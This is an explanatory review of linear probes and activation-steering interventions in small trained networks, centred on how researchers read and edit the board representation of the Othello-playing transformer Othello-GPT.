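# Linear probes and directional interventions in small trained networks: what has been read, what has been steered

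## Linear probes and interventions along a direction

Linear probes and directional interventions are two methods of interpretability research, which studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the numbers inside a network to test whether they reveal some fact, such as which disc lies on a given square of a game board. A directional intervention adds a fixed vector to those numbers while the network runs, to test whether its behaviour changes in the expected way. Researchers have tried both methods on small networks that play Othello or chess, find their way through mazes, or solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In some of these networks, researchers can use the same vector to read a fact and to change it, but in others the edit fails or works only one way.

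### Activations and probes

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers the layers compute for a particular input are the network's activations. The activations at one place in the network form a vector h, which we can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per activation.

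The layout of these vectors depends on the architecture. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, processes a sequence of tokens. In a game, each token might be a move. At every position, the transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to this vector. In Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on lists of Othello moves, the vector has 512 entries. A convolutional network processes a picture or a grid, and its activations form a stack of two-dimensional grids called channels, whose cells correspond to places in the input.

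The term "probe" in this sense goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Their probe computes

softmax(Wh + b).

The matrix W has one row for each possible answer. The dot product of a row with h (multiply matching entries, then sum) gives a score for that answer, b shifts the scores, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts only W and b, not the network, to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct answer shrinks. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. The researcher then scores the probe on held-out data, which are inputs not used to fit it. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) gave their Othello-GPT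 probe three possible answers for each of the 64 squares and tested it on 1,000 held-out games.

With only two possible answers, the probabilities depend only on w·h + b, where w is the difference between the two rows of W and b is now a single number. So a probe for a yes-or-no fact amounts to one vector w in activation space. This is the first example of a direction, a vector along which one feature supposedly varies.

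A linear probe measures how easily information can be read from a layer. Later layers of a network can never hold more information about the input than earlier ones, but they can make it easier to read. Alain and Bengio compare this to a photograph of a lion stored as raw computer code, which contains everything the picture does, though nobody could quickly spot the lion in it. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their probes fell from 0.99 on the raw pixels to 0.31 at the last block of layers. A linear probe also has little capacity to work out the answer itself, whereas a more powerful probe might do so. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes a test in which Hewitt and Liang gave probes randomly assigned labels that only memorisation could reproduce. The gap between scores on real and random labels tended to be smaller for nonlinear probes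 than for linear ones, so a high score from a nonlinear probe may reflect the probe more than the network.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear probes would work well if networks stored facts in a particular format. The linear representation hypothesis says that they do. In the version that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, made popular, networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. If features 1, 2, 3 and so on have strengths x₁, x₂, x₃, the activation vector is

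h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where each Wᵢ is the direction for one feature. The features themselves may be complicated functions of the input, as the state of a board is of the moves that led to it. Only the last step, from feature strengths to activations, has to be linear. The classic illustration comes from word embeddings, vectors that stand for words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen".

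A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues showed in toy networks that training can represent more features than that by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which they call superposition. The features then interfere with one another, so a strong feature also produces weak readings for several others. The benefit of representing more features outweighs this interference when most features are absent most of the time.

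Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo this packing without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In its basic form it computes f = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then reconstructs the activations as ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σ|fᵢ|. The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second keeps most entries of f at zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction for one feature, and after training, researchers check which inputs activate that feature. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) expanded a chess-playing transformer's vectors of 768 activations into dictionaries of 12,288 features. Nothing in the training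 objective ties a feature to a piece, a colour or a square, and Davis and colleagues suspect that this is why their autoencoders worked poorly for editing the model's representation of the board.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that had used the term "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, up from five by the end of 2022. They separate a strong version, that all features are linear directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has known counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, and some recurrent networks store the position of a token in nested shells. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a failed feature was not one of the linear ones. Lee and colleagues therefore want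 researchers to specify the network, layer, feature and data for every claim. The data mattered for GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, which solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

The word "linear" also has several meanings. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three: pairs of inputs that differ in one concept differ by parallel vectors; a linear probe can measure the concept; and adding a vector can change the concept without changing others. They prove that the three correspond under a suitable way of measuring angles. Lee and colleagues point out that the proof covers only a network's final layer, while researchers usually find probes and edits most effective in the middle layers. Researchers therefore need to test case by case whether a direction that measures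 a concept in those layers can also change it.

### Adding a vector

The edit itself is one line:

h' = h + a·v.

Here h is the activation vector at a chosen layer, v is a direction, and a is the strength of the edit. The network finishes its computation from h'. Davis and colleagues scaled v to half the length of the normalised activation vector. Much smaller edits did little or nothing, and edits more than ten times as large made the chess network output nonsense. When v is a probe's own weight vector w, raising the probe's reading by δ requires a = δ/‖w‖², because w·(h + a·w) = w·h + a‖w‖².

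The direction v can come from a probe's weights. Nanda and colleagues pushed the residual stream along the probe's vector for "mine" to turn a square from "yours" to "mine". The method works for any fact that a researcher can label, but a probe can exploit any correlation in its training data. Park and colleagues give the example of a probe for French, which could also learn to respond to maleness if the French texts were disproportionately about men.

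Researchers can compute a difference vector without a probe by running the network on two matched inputs, such as a maze with a goal and the same maze without it, and subtracting one set of activations from the other. They often average over many such pairs. The vector also reflects any other differences between the inputs. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that a direction recovered from a finite set of contrasting examples can pick up other factors that happen to co-occur with the target.

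Sometimes a researcher finds the direction v by inspecting the activations. If one channel of a convolutional network is active wherever the goal is, the edit can raise or lower a few cells of that channel, so v is zero everywhere else. Elhage and colleagues explain that this makes sense when a function such as ReLU acts on each activation separately, because that encourages features to line up with individual activations. Word embeddings lack this property. One could multiply them by any invertible matrix, undo the change in the next layer's weights, and get an equivalent model with different embedding entries.

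By the same argument, probe weights differ from difference vectors, although a computer stores both as lists of the same length. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that the two behave differently under a change of coordinates. If both equal (1, 1), and we multiply the first activation by 10 everywhere and have the next layer divide it by 10, the network computes what it did before. The difference vector becomes (10, 1), but the probe must become (0.1, 1) to keep giving the same readings, so the two vectors now lie about 79 degrees apart. A difference vector describes how activations move when a fact changes, while probe weights describe how to measure the fact. Editing with probe weights assumes that the two roughly agree, and it worked in Othello-GPT.

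### Decodable, used, controllable

Three claims about a network are easy to confuse. A fact is decodable if a probe predicts it from activations on held-out data. The network uses the fact if its output depends on the activations that encode the fact. The fact is controllable by a given edit if that edit makes the network behave as the altered fact would require.

Even in a network with only two activations, h = (h₁, h₂), adding a probe's weight vector to the activations can raise the probe's score without changing the network's output. Suppose the probe has weights w = (1, 1), so it computes h₁ + h₂, and the next layer has weights r = (1, −1), so the output is h₁ − h₂. Adding w to h raises the probe's score by w·w = 1 + 1 = 2 but changes the output by r·w = 1 − 1 = 0.

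Adding a probe's weight vector to a network's activations can leave the output unchanged even when the network uses the fact that the probe reads, because the network may read it along a different direction. Suppose the probe has weights w = (1, 1) and the output is the first activation minus the second, so adding w never changes the output. Let y be 1 when the fact is true and 0 when it is false. If the activations are (y, y), the probe reads 2y and the output is always 0, so the network does ignore the fact. Now suppose the activations are (2y + n, −n), where n is an unrelated quantity that varies from input to input. The probe still reads exactly 2y, and training would favour the weights (1, 1) because they cancel n. But the output is now 2y + 2n, which depends on the fact. A true and a false input with the same n differ by (2, 0), and adding that vector to the activations raises the output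 by 2.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a probe's direction into sparse-autoencoder features. Some features mattered only to the probe, and altering them changed its output without changing the model's behaviour. Other features mattered to both the probe and the model, and removing them flipped the model's output far more often than removing the same number of probe-only or random features.

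Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, studied whether task progress can be read and steered in a robot-control network that takes camera images and a written instruction. A linear probe at an early layer predicted how much of the task remained with an R² of 0.95, meaning that its predictions accounted for 95% of the variation. Changing the object named in the instruction hardly affected the predictions, so the probe was probably relying on the images alone. The researchers then shifted the activations along the probe's direction to simulate a fifth of the task being done. The predictions of probes on later layers did not change, and the robot's actions did not come to resemble those of the later stage. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that task progress is not steerable. However, they tested only one direction at one layer, in five demonstrations,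 so it is safer to conclude only that this direction gives no control.

### Checks on probes and edits

Probe accuracy means little without a baseline. The oldest baseline is a network of the same design with random, untrained weights. Alain and Bengio found that a probe had an error rate of 8% on the raw pixels of handwritten digits, and 2% after the pixels had passed through untrained layers. Random layers can make an input easier to read, so a probe's accuracy on a trained network is evidence of learning only if it exceeds the accuracy on the untrained one.

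A second comparison leaves the network out altogether. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the accuracy that simple summaries of the input already give the floor, and the best accuracy that the full input allows the ceiling. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe recovers this share of it:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg applied the formula to a network trained on gene activity in single cells. On one dataset, the probe reached an R² of 0.81, while a summary that ignored gene activity reached 0.60. On another, the probe reached 0.57 and the summary 0.13. The probe recovered similar shares of the headroom on the two datasets, 57% and 52%. A probe can also fall below the floor and score negative, as one early probe of Othello-GPT does. The score depends on which simple summary is chosen as the floor, and a floor that is too low makes the network look better than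 it is. A high share also doesn't show that the network uses what the probe found.

Researchers address that question with activation patching, also called resampling. They run the network on a source input and save its activations, then run it on a target input and overwrite some of the activations with the saved ones. If the output moves towards the source's output, the overwritten activations carry something that the network uses. In the two-activation example, patching in the activations of a true input with the same n would change the output by 2 in the network that uses the fact and by 0 in the one that ignores it. Patching doesn't require guessing a direction, but it replaces everything stored in the overwritten activations at once, so it gives better evidence of where useful information is than of what that information is.

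Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both probes and patching on an image transformer that counts objects. In its middle layers, they copied a square's activations from a picture with two objects into a run on a picture containing only that square. The answer changed from 1 to 2, even though probes could barely read the count from such activations. In the final layers, probes read the count with over 90% accuracy, but patching had no effect. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a fact, because the network may encode the fact in a form that a linear probe misses.

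Edits also need a baseline, usually the null intervention, which scores the unedited output against the target of the edit. Davis and colleagues tried to delete a piece from a chess network's representation of the position, and measured how much probability the network then gave to moves that are legal without the piece. Edits with sparse autoencoders scored about 41%, no better than the unedited network, which scored 41% because most positions offer plenty of legal moves that do not involve the missing piece. Edits with ordinary probe weights scored 88%. As a further control, they added random vectors of the same length as the probe vectors. The network's preferred move stayed the same in 98.75% of cases with the random vectors and 0.05% with the probe vectors, so the size of the probe vectors alone does not explain their effect.

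### Why small networks

All of these checks require knowing the right answer. In a board game, a short program can compute the true position after every move, label millions of activations for a probe, and list the moves an edited position would allow. Researchers can then score an edit as correct or incorrect, whereas in ordinary language they could often say only that the result looks plausible. The rules also suggest which properties to look for, and Belinkov notes that a probe can find only properties somebody chose in advance. Small networks also take little compute to run, so researchers can test many edits. Davis and colleagues sampled 498,058 edits and controls for one comparison.

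Probe results mean different things in two kinds of network. The first kind, sequence models, includes Othello-GPT and the chess transformers trained on game records. They receive only a list of moves, never the board, and learn to predict the next move. Recovering the position from that list takes computation, because in Othello a disc that Black played on move 5 may have changed colour several times by move 30. A summary of the moves that leaves out the captures gets many squares right and many wrong. If a probe correctly reads most of the squares that this summary gets wrong, that is evidence that the network computes the board position.

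A policy network, by contrast, is trained by reinforcement learning, from rewards, to choose an agent's next action. It usually sees the world state directly, including the walls of the maze and the position of the goal. A probe that finds these in the activations shows almost nothing, because the baseline accuracy is already near the maximum. The informative targets are facts about the agent that are not given directly in the input, such as which of several visible objects it is heading for, or which way it will push a box some moves from now. Even these need a baseline, because a crude rule such as "it goes to the nearest one" may predict them fairly well. Edits are also harder to grade than in Othello, where an altered board has a definite list of legal moves. An agent whose goal has been moved may take any of several sensible routes to it, or set off in the right direction and stop halfway.

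## Othello-GPT: reading and editing the board

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained Othello-GPT to predict legal moves without telling it the rules. They could read the board position from its activations and change its predicted moves by editing those activations, but they needed nonlinear probes for both. Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe works just as well if the labels record whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black or white. They could also change the model's representation of a disc by adding a vector to its activations.

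### The game and the network

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on a board with rows A to H and columns 1 to 8. The game begins with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, and Black moves first. A move is legal if the square is empty and the new disc traps an unbroken line of one or more opposing discs between itself and another disc of the mover's colour. The line can run along a row, column or diagonal. All the trapped discs then change colour, but no disc ever leaves its square. A player without a legal move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move.

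The network has eight layers, each with eight attention heads, and a residual stream of 512 activations. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that it has 25.3 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. The tokens start as random vectors, so nothing in the input indicates that C4 is directly below B4.

Li and colleagues trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Strategy doesn't help predict random moves, so the best a network can do is spread its probability evenly over the legal ones. On new games, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. For a second version, trained on championship games, the rate was 5.17%.

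To test whether the network had memorised its training games, the researchers trained another copy on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. The copy's error rate on games without this restriction was still only 0.02%, which memorised sequences cannot explain.

### The first probes and edits

Li and colleagues asked their probes whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% that linear probes reached on an untrained network. They then tried a probe with one hidden layer, which computes

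softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂h)).

The nonlinear probe's error fell to 1.7% after the seventh layer of the trained network but never got below 25.4% on the untrained one. The probe was therefore not just computing the board from the moves by itself, since it would then have done well on the untrained network too. The researchers concluded that the trained network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

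A nonlinear probe doesn't supply a single vector to add, so they edited the activations by gradient descent:

h' = h − α·∂L/∂h.

L is the cross-entropy between the probe's output and the researchers' target board. The researchers kept the probe's weights fixed and changed the activations, the reverse of training a probe. They edited the activations at the latest move, let the network compute the next layer, edited again, and continued to the last layer.

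Each of the 2,000 test cases changed one square. Half of the altered boards could arise in a legal game and half could not. If the altered board had N legal moves, the score was the number of illegal moves among the network's top N predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them. The edits averaged 0.12 errors on the reachable boards and 0.06 on the unreachable ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 for the null intervention. The unreachable boards are a stringent test because the network could not have learned from any training game which moves are legal there.

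These edits show that the network uses the activations the probe reads. They don't show what form the information takes, because a nonlinear probe might be combining simpler facts that the network represents linearly.

### Mine and yours

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda looked at individual neurons. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. In both cases the disc on D1 belonged to the opponent and the disc on E2 to the player about to move. Linear probes for black and white also became nearly perfect when Nanda trained one on odd moves and another on even moves, and the two probes' vectors were close to negatives of each other.

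Nanda and colleagues therefore trained one linear probe on all moves with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means a disc of the player about to move. They reported these accuracies, in per cent, at eight successive points in the network:

| Point in the network | Linear probe, black/white/empty | Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | Linear probe, mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
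| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The first row probably exaggerates the difference. Judging by the layer-by-layer figures of Li and colleagues, the two black/white columns start before the first layer, whereas the mine/yours column seems to start after it. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, compared the two codings layer by layer in a network of their own. Linear probe accuracy for mine/yours rose from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.5% after the sixth, while accuracy for black/white barely changed, from 75.7% to 75.4%.

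### Why ownership is linear and colour is not

Let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. For a disc on some square, let o be +1 if it is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let c be +1 if it is black and −1 if it is white. Then

c = t·o.

For example, if White is about to move (t = −1) and the disc is "yours" (o = −1), the product is +1 and the disc is black.

Suppose that the network stores t and o along two directions. A linear probe that uses only these can compute a·t + b·o + k, and it needs a positive result for black and a negative one for white. A disc is black when t and o are both +1 or both −1, which requires

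a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0.

Adding these gives k > 0. A disc is white when t and o differ, which requires

a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0.

Adding these gives k < 0, so no choice of a, b and k works. If the four combinations are equally common, the colour is uncorrelated with both t and o. The best fit under cross-entropy then has a and b equal to zero, and the probe does no better than chance.

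This also explains why the black/white probe stays near 75%. A square is empty unless its token is in the list of moves, so emptiness is easy to read linearly. About 47% of squares are empty on average over a full game. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 0.47 + 0.53/2, or 73.5%.

One hidden layer is enough to compute the product, because

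t·o = ReLU(t + o) + ReLU(−t − o) − 1.

If t and o agree, one ReLU term is 2 and the other is 0, so the result is 1. If they differ, both terms are 0 and the result is −1. The original nonlinear probe may therefore have been multiplying two linear features, as Nanda conjectured.

For this to work, the network must also store whose turn it is. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained a new copy on 5 million games, and a linear probe identified whose turn it was with over 99% accuracy. In one example where it was White's turn, Baldwin added the "Black to play" vector after the first layer, and the network predicted Black's legal moves and two wrong ones. Its later layers also recomputed which discs were "mine", though with some mistakes.

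The first linear probes therefore failed because they labelled discs "black" and "white", as somebody looking at a board naturally would. Labelling them "mine" and "yours" makes the rules for a legal move the same for both players. Chess models trained on game records use a similar relative coding.

### What the probes add to a list of placements

Garg calculated floors for the Othello-GPT probes from three summaries of the moves, none of which accounts for discs changing colour. The move number and the location of the square gave an accuracy of 0.62. Adding whether a player had used the square in the last four moves, and how far it was from the latest move, raised this to 0.66. Adding who placed a disc there, and how long ago, raised it to 0.80 for black/white and 0.81 for mine/yours.

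Garg's linear black/white probe on Othello-GPT scored 0.74, below the floor of 0.80. The ceiling is 1, because the moves fully determine the board, so the probe's share of the headroom is

(0.74 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = −0.30.

The linear mine/yours probe scored 0.99 and recovered 92% of the headroom. A nonlinear black/white probe scored 0.89 and recovered 45%.

A probe on the network's activations could score below the floor even if the activations contain information that the placement summary lacks. Garg checked for this by giving linear probes both the summary and the activations. Adding the activations changed accuracy by −0.001 for black/white and raised it by 0.18 for mine/yours. The mine/yours result is good evidence that the network computes captures, but the black/white score of about 75% is no evidence of that.

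The 92% still depends on the choice of summary. A summary that included a rough rule for captures would raise the floor, so less of the probes' accuracy could be attributed to the network. But Garg trained each square's probe on only about 4,700 positions, and probes trained on more data might recover more.

The activations may also contain only one linear copy of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a probe after layer 5 that was 99.4% accurate. When the researchers removed the probe's directions from the activations and trained a new probe, accuracy fell to 33%, the same as guessing randomly among three answers. That is suspiciously low, since always answering "empty" should do better. If the result holds, there is no second linear copy in the same layer to counteract an edit along the probe's directions.

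### Editing one disc

Suppose Black opens with C5. This traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. It is now White's turn, so white discs are "mine" and black discs are "yours". An edit that changes D5 from "yours" to "mine" should change the legal moves as follows:

| Board | Mine (white) | Yours (black) | Legal moves for White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | E4 | C5, D4, D5, E5 | C4, C6, E6 |
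| D5 changed | D5, E4 | C5, D4, E5 | B5, C4, D3, E6, F5 |

C6 was legal because a white disc there would trap D5 on the diagonal to E4. With D5 white, C6 traps nothing and is no longer legal. White can now make three new moves that use D5 as the far end of a line: B5 would trap C5, D3 would trap D4, and F5 would trap E5.

The edit works like this:

1. Run the network on the token C5 and take the residual stream h at that token after the first layer.
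2. Take the three weight vectors of that layer's probe for D5: w_mine, w_yours and w_empty. The score w_yours·h should be the highest, because D5 is still black.
3. Replace h with h + α·w_mine/‖w_mine‖. This raises the "mine" score by α‖w_mine‖. If w_mine and w_yours point in roughly opposite directions, it also lowers the "yours" score.
4. Let the next layer compute its output from the edited vector, then repeat the edit with the probe for that layer. Continue to the last layer.
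5. Take the five moves with the highest probabilities and compare them with the five legal moves on the changed board.

If the unedited network predicts exactly C4, C6 and E6, it makes four errors against the new list, compared with zero after a perfect edit. C6 is a false positive, and B5, D3 and F5 are missing.

Researchers would normally use a later position. Nanda excluded the first and last five moves when training the probe, and found that the residual stream's norm is about 20 times as large at the first move as at any other. An edit that works later in the game might therefore be too weak after a single move.

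### How well the edits work

Nanda and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 cases. They flipped discs between "mine" and "yours", and also erased discs by adding the "empty" vector. The mean number of errors per position was:

| Method | Flipping a disc | Erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| Null intervention | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Gradient edit with a nonlinear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding the linear probe's vector | 0.10 | 0.02 |

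A mean of 0.10 implies that at least 90% of positions had no errors, and a mean of 0.02 implies at least 98%. For flipping, the difference between 0.10 and 0.12 is too small to matter. The linear edit's advantage is that it achieves the same result with one known vector per layer.

The erasing result is especially informative because it creates a contradiction that never occurs in training. The move list still puts a disc on the square, but the network predicts moves as if the square were empty, so it must be using the activations and not just rereading the move list at the end.

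This scoring method considers only which moves rank highest. In Nanda's first trials, newly legal moves tended to receive less probability than moves that had been legal all along, and a count of the top N can miss this difference. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, counted a move as predicted only if its probability exceeded 1%. Their linear edits still made almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. However, they tried many combinations of strengths for each test position, from 0.25 to 2.5 per square. Their result therefore shows that a suitable strength usually exists, but is weaker evidence of how well a strength chosen in advance would work.

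An ordinary probe has 192 vectors, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. The same researchers replaced these with 64 vectors for squares, three for states, and a shared linear map from the activations that combines the two. This probe had 57.5% as many weights and still reached 99% accuracy. The square vectors also reflected the layout of the board, with about 60% of each one's nearest neighbours representing neighbouring squares on the board. The researchers don't claim that the network itself builds the board from separate square and state vectors.

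Other groups have found similar representations in newly trained networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board layout. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on ordinary Othello and on variants with different rules. Linear probes could read "mine", "yours" and "empty" in every game, and adding the probes' vectors again changed the predicted moves.

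Some of these networks learned two games at once, such as ordinary Othello and a variant in which players remove trapped discs instead of flipping them. Chawla and colleagues found that the probe vectors for these two games had an average cosine similarity of about 0.67, or an angle of about 48 degrees. Even so, editing the board in one game with the other game's vectors worked almost as well as using its own. An edit evidently doesn't need the exact direction the network uses. This helps explain why probe weights work for editing here, even though they are meant for reading a fact from the activations and don't describe how the activations change with it.

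### Where the edits work

Editing a single layer is less reliable than editing several. Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that later layers may still use information about the original board from earlier layers, or may reverse the edit. Li and colleagues saw something like a reversal in one example. They flipped a disc on C4 after the fifth layer, and the sixth layer changed it back. The change lasted once they repeated the edit in later layers.

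A single edit in a middle layer can still be enough. When Baldwin changed two discs after the fourth layer, one in each direction, the network gave roughly equal probability to the newly legal moves and almost none to the newly illegal ones. But this was one example, and the strength of the edit was tuned by hand.

Hazineh and colleagues compared layers more systematically. At a given point in a game, they chose two possible next moves and ran the network on each. They then edited one layer after the second move so that the probe would decode the board produced by the first. A successful edit should make the network's output resemble its output after the first move. Averaged over 50 games, the edits did this mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Late in the game, the network may rely partly on shortcuts that don't need the whole board.

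Edits in the last two layers had no effect, although probes there were at or near their most accurate. By then the network has probably finished using the board to work out its moves, and too little computation remains for an edit to change them. High probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to where an edit will work. Baldwin reached a similar conclusion by overwriting the entire residual stream with activations computed backwards from a chosen board. In roughly 28,000 trials, this worked best after layers 4 and 5, while the probes were most accurate at layer 6.

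Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks. A network with one layer and one attention head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and probes could read the board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of deeper ones. But edits to one-layer networks did not work, and the researchers conclude that these networks do not use the board they represent. The test can't quite establish that, because a one-layer network's first layer is also its last, and edits to the last layer failed in the eight-layer network too. A network with four layers and one head responded to edits much as the full-sized one did, so this kind of control doesn't require a large network.

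Edits can also affect more than the intended square. In an example from Baldwin, changing A1 from white to black should not have changed the legal moves. But the vectors for A1 and B2 were not at right angles, so the edit also turned B2 black in the probe's reading, and the network wrongly gave the legal move B4 a low probability. The overlap may come from the network itself, or from the probe having learned that the two squares often match.

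Baldwin had much less success editing which corner of the board a player favoured. The training games for this experiment came from players who chose the legal move nearest their favoured corner 80% of the time. A linear probe identified that corner with up to 99% accuracy, but much of this accuracy came from the position of the discs, since a similar probe on a network trained only on unbiased games reached 93%. Adding the vector for a different corner sometimes changed the network's first choice, but the previously favoured move remained more likely than other legal moves. Baldwin never completely reversed a preference, and stronger edits made the network give similar probabilities to all moves, legal or not.

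## Othello-GPT: how the board is computed and used

Editing Othello-GPT's activations along the board directions changes its predicted moves, so the network uses those directions. The edits don't show how it computes the board from a list of moves, or whether it always needs the full board to find the legal moves. Researchers have since traced parts of both computations, and the results only partly fit the idea that the network first computes the board and then reads the legal moves from it.

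### Empty squares

Emptiness is the easiest part of the board to compute, because the network only has to check whether a square's token appears in the move list. Attention heads can do this. Each head copies information from earlier positions in the sequence to the current one, multiplying it by two learned matrices, V and O, on the way. Nanda and colleagues computed what each head in the first layer would copy for a move m:

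played(m) = E(m)·V·O,

where E(m) is the vector for the move's token. If the probe's "empty" vector for a square measures the absence of that move, it should point the opposite way. Taking the best-matching head for each square, the average cosine similarity was −0.862, an angle of about 150 degrees. Two random vectors of this length would be close to a right angle.

Consistent with this, the probe's accuracy at distinguishing empty from occupied squares rose from 76.8% before the first layer's attention heads to 98.9% immediately after them. Some of these heads copy only the moves of the player about to move, and others only the opponent's. Later layers therefore have information about who placed each disc, which is a reasonable first guess at who owns it now.

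### Discs that have just changed colour

That guess fails when a disc has changed colour. Nanda and colleagues trained another linear probe to identify the discs that the latest move had flipped. Most squares don't flip on any given move, so a probe that always answered "not flipped" would have high accuracy. The researchers instead reported the F1 score, which is

2PR/(P + R).

Precision (P) is the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of flipped discs that the probe finds. The score rose from 75% at the first point in the network to 97% at the sixth.

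To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers picked a disc that had just flipped and subtracted its "flipped" vector. If Black's opening move has just turned a white disc black, for example, the edit should make the network predict moves as if that disc were still white. The edited network made 0.486 errors per position, compared with 1.686 for the null intervention, a 71% reduction. In the earlier tests, which used a different set of boards, adding the "mine" or "yours" vector reduced errors by 96%.

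Part of this effect may come from overlap between the "flipped" and "yours" vectors rather than from flipping itself. A disc that has just flipped always belongs to the player who just moved, so it is "yours" from the next player's perspective. If the two vectors do overlap, subtracting the "flipped" vector also subtracts part of the "yours" vector.

### Many local rules

Othello-GPT has to compute most of the board in parallel. A person would update the board after every move, flipping the captured discs each time, but a game can last 60 moves and the model's eight layers can carry out only eight steps in sequence. The model also can't start from a finished board that it computed at the previous move, because a layer can only use what earlier layers produced at earlier positions.

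One account is that Othello-GPT computes the board by applying many rough rules, each covering a small part of it. The evidence comes from the model's neurons, of which there are 2,048 in each layer. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the activations it receives, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes a neuron in layer 1 that fires if a player has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. When it fires, it pushes the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

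This is correct if the opponent's disc on A4 has trapped B4 and C4 against another of the opponent's discs on D4. But the neuron's activation doesn't depend on who owned those discs, so it can also fire when the move on A4 captured something along a different line. Later layers then have to correct the mistake. The rule applies only to these squares, so other neurons must handle the same pattern elsewhere on the board. On this account, the effects of many such rules add up along the board directions.

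The network has enough neurons for a long list of rules. Its eight layers contain 16,384 neurons, and a move can trap discs along 960 different lines, counting every combination of playable square, direction and length. However, finding a neuron for each line wouldn't show that the network lacks an exact method, because an exact method that ran in parallel would also check each line separately. Neurons that misfire and need correcting are better evidence that the network uses rough rules.

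*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh et al.) automated the search for these neurons by fitting a decision tree to each one. The tree predicts the neuron's activation through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state of each square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 (45%), a tree with at most four questions in a row accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation. Some of the others may follow longer rules, since identifying a line that traps three discs takes five questions: one for the empty square, three for the opposing discs and one for the mover's own disc.

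The researchers then replaced well-predicted neurons with the outputs of their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons, or fixing each at its average value, made the network's predictions much worse, especially in layers 5 and 6.

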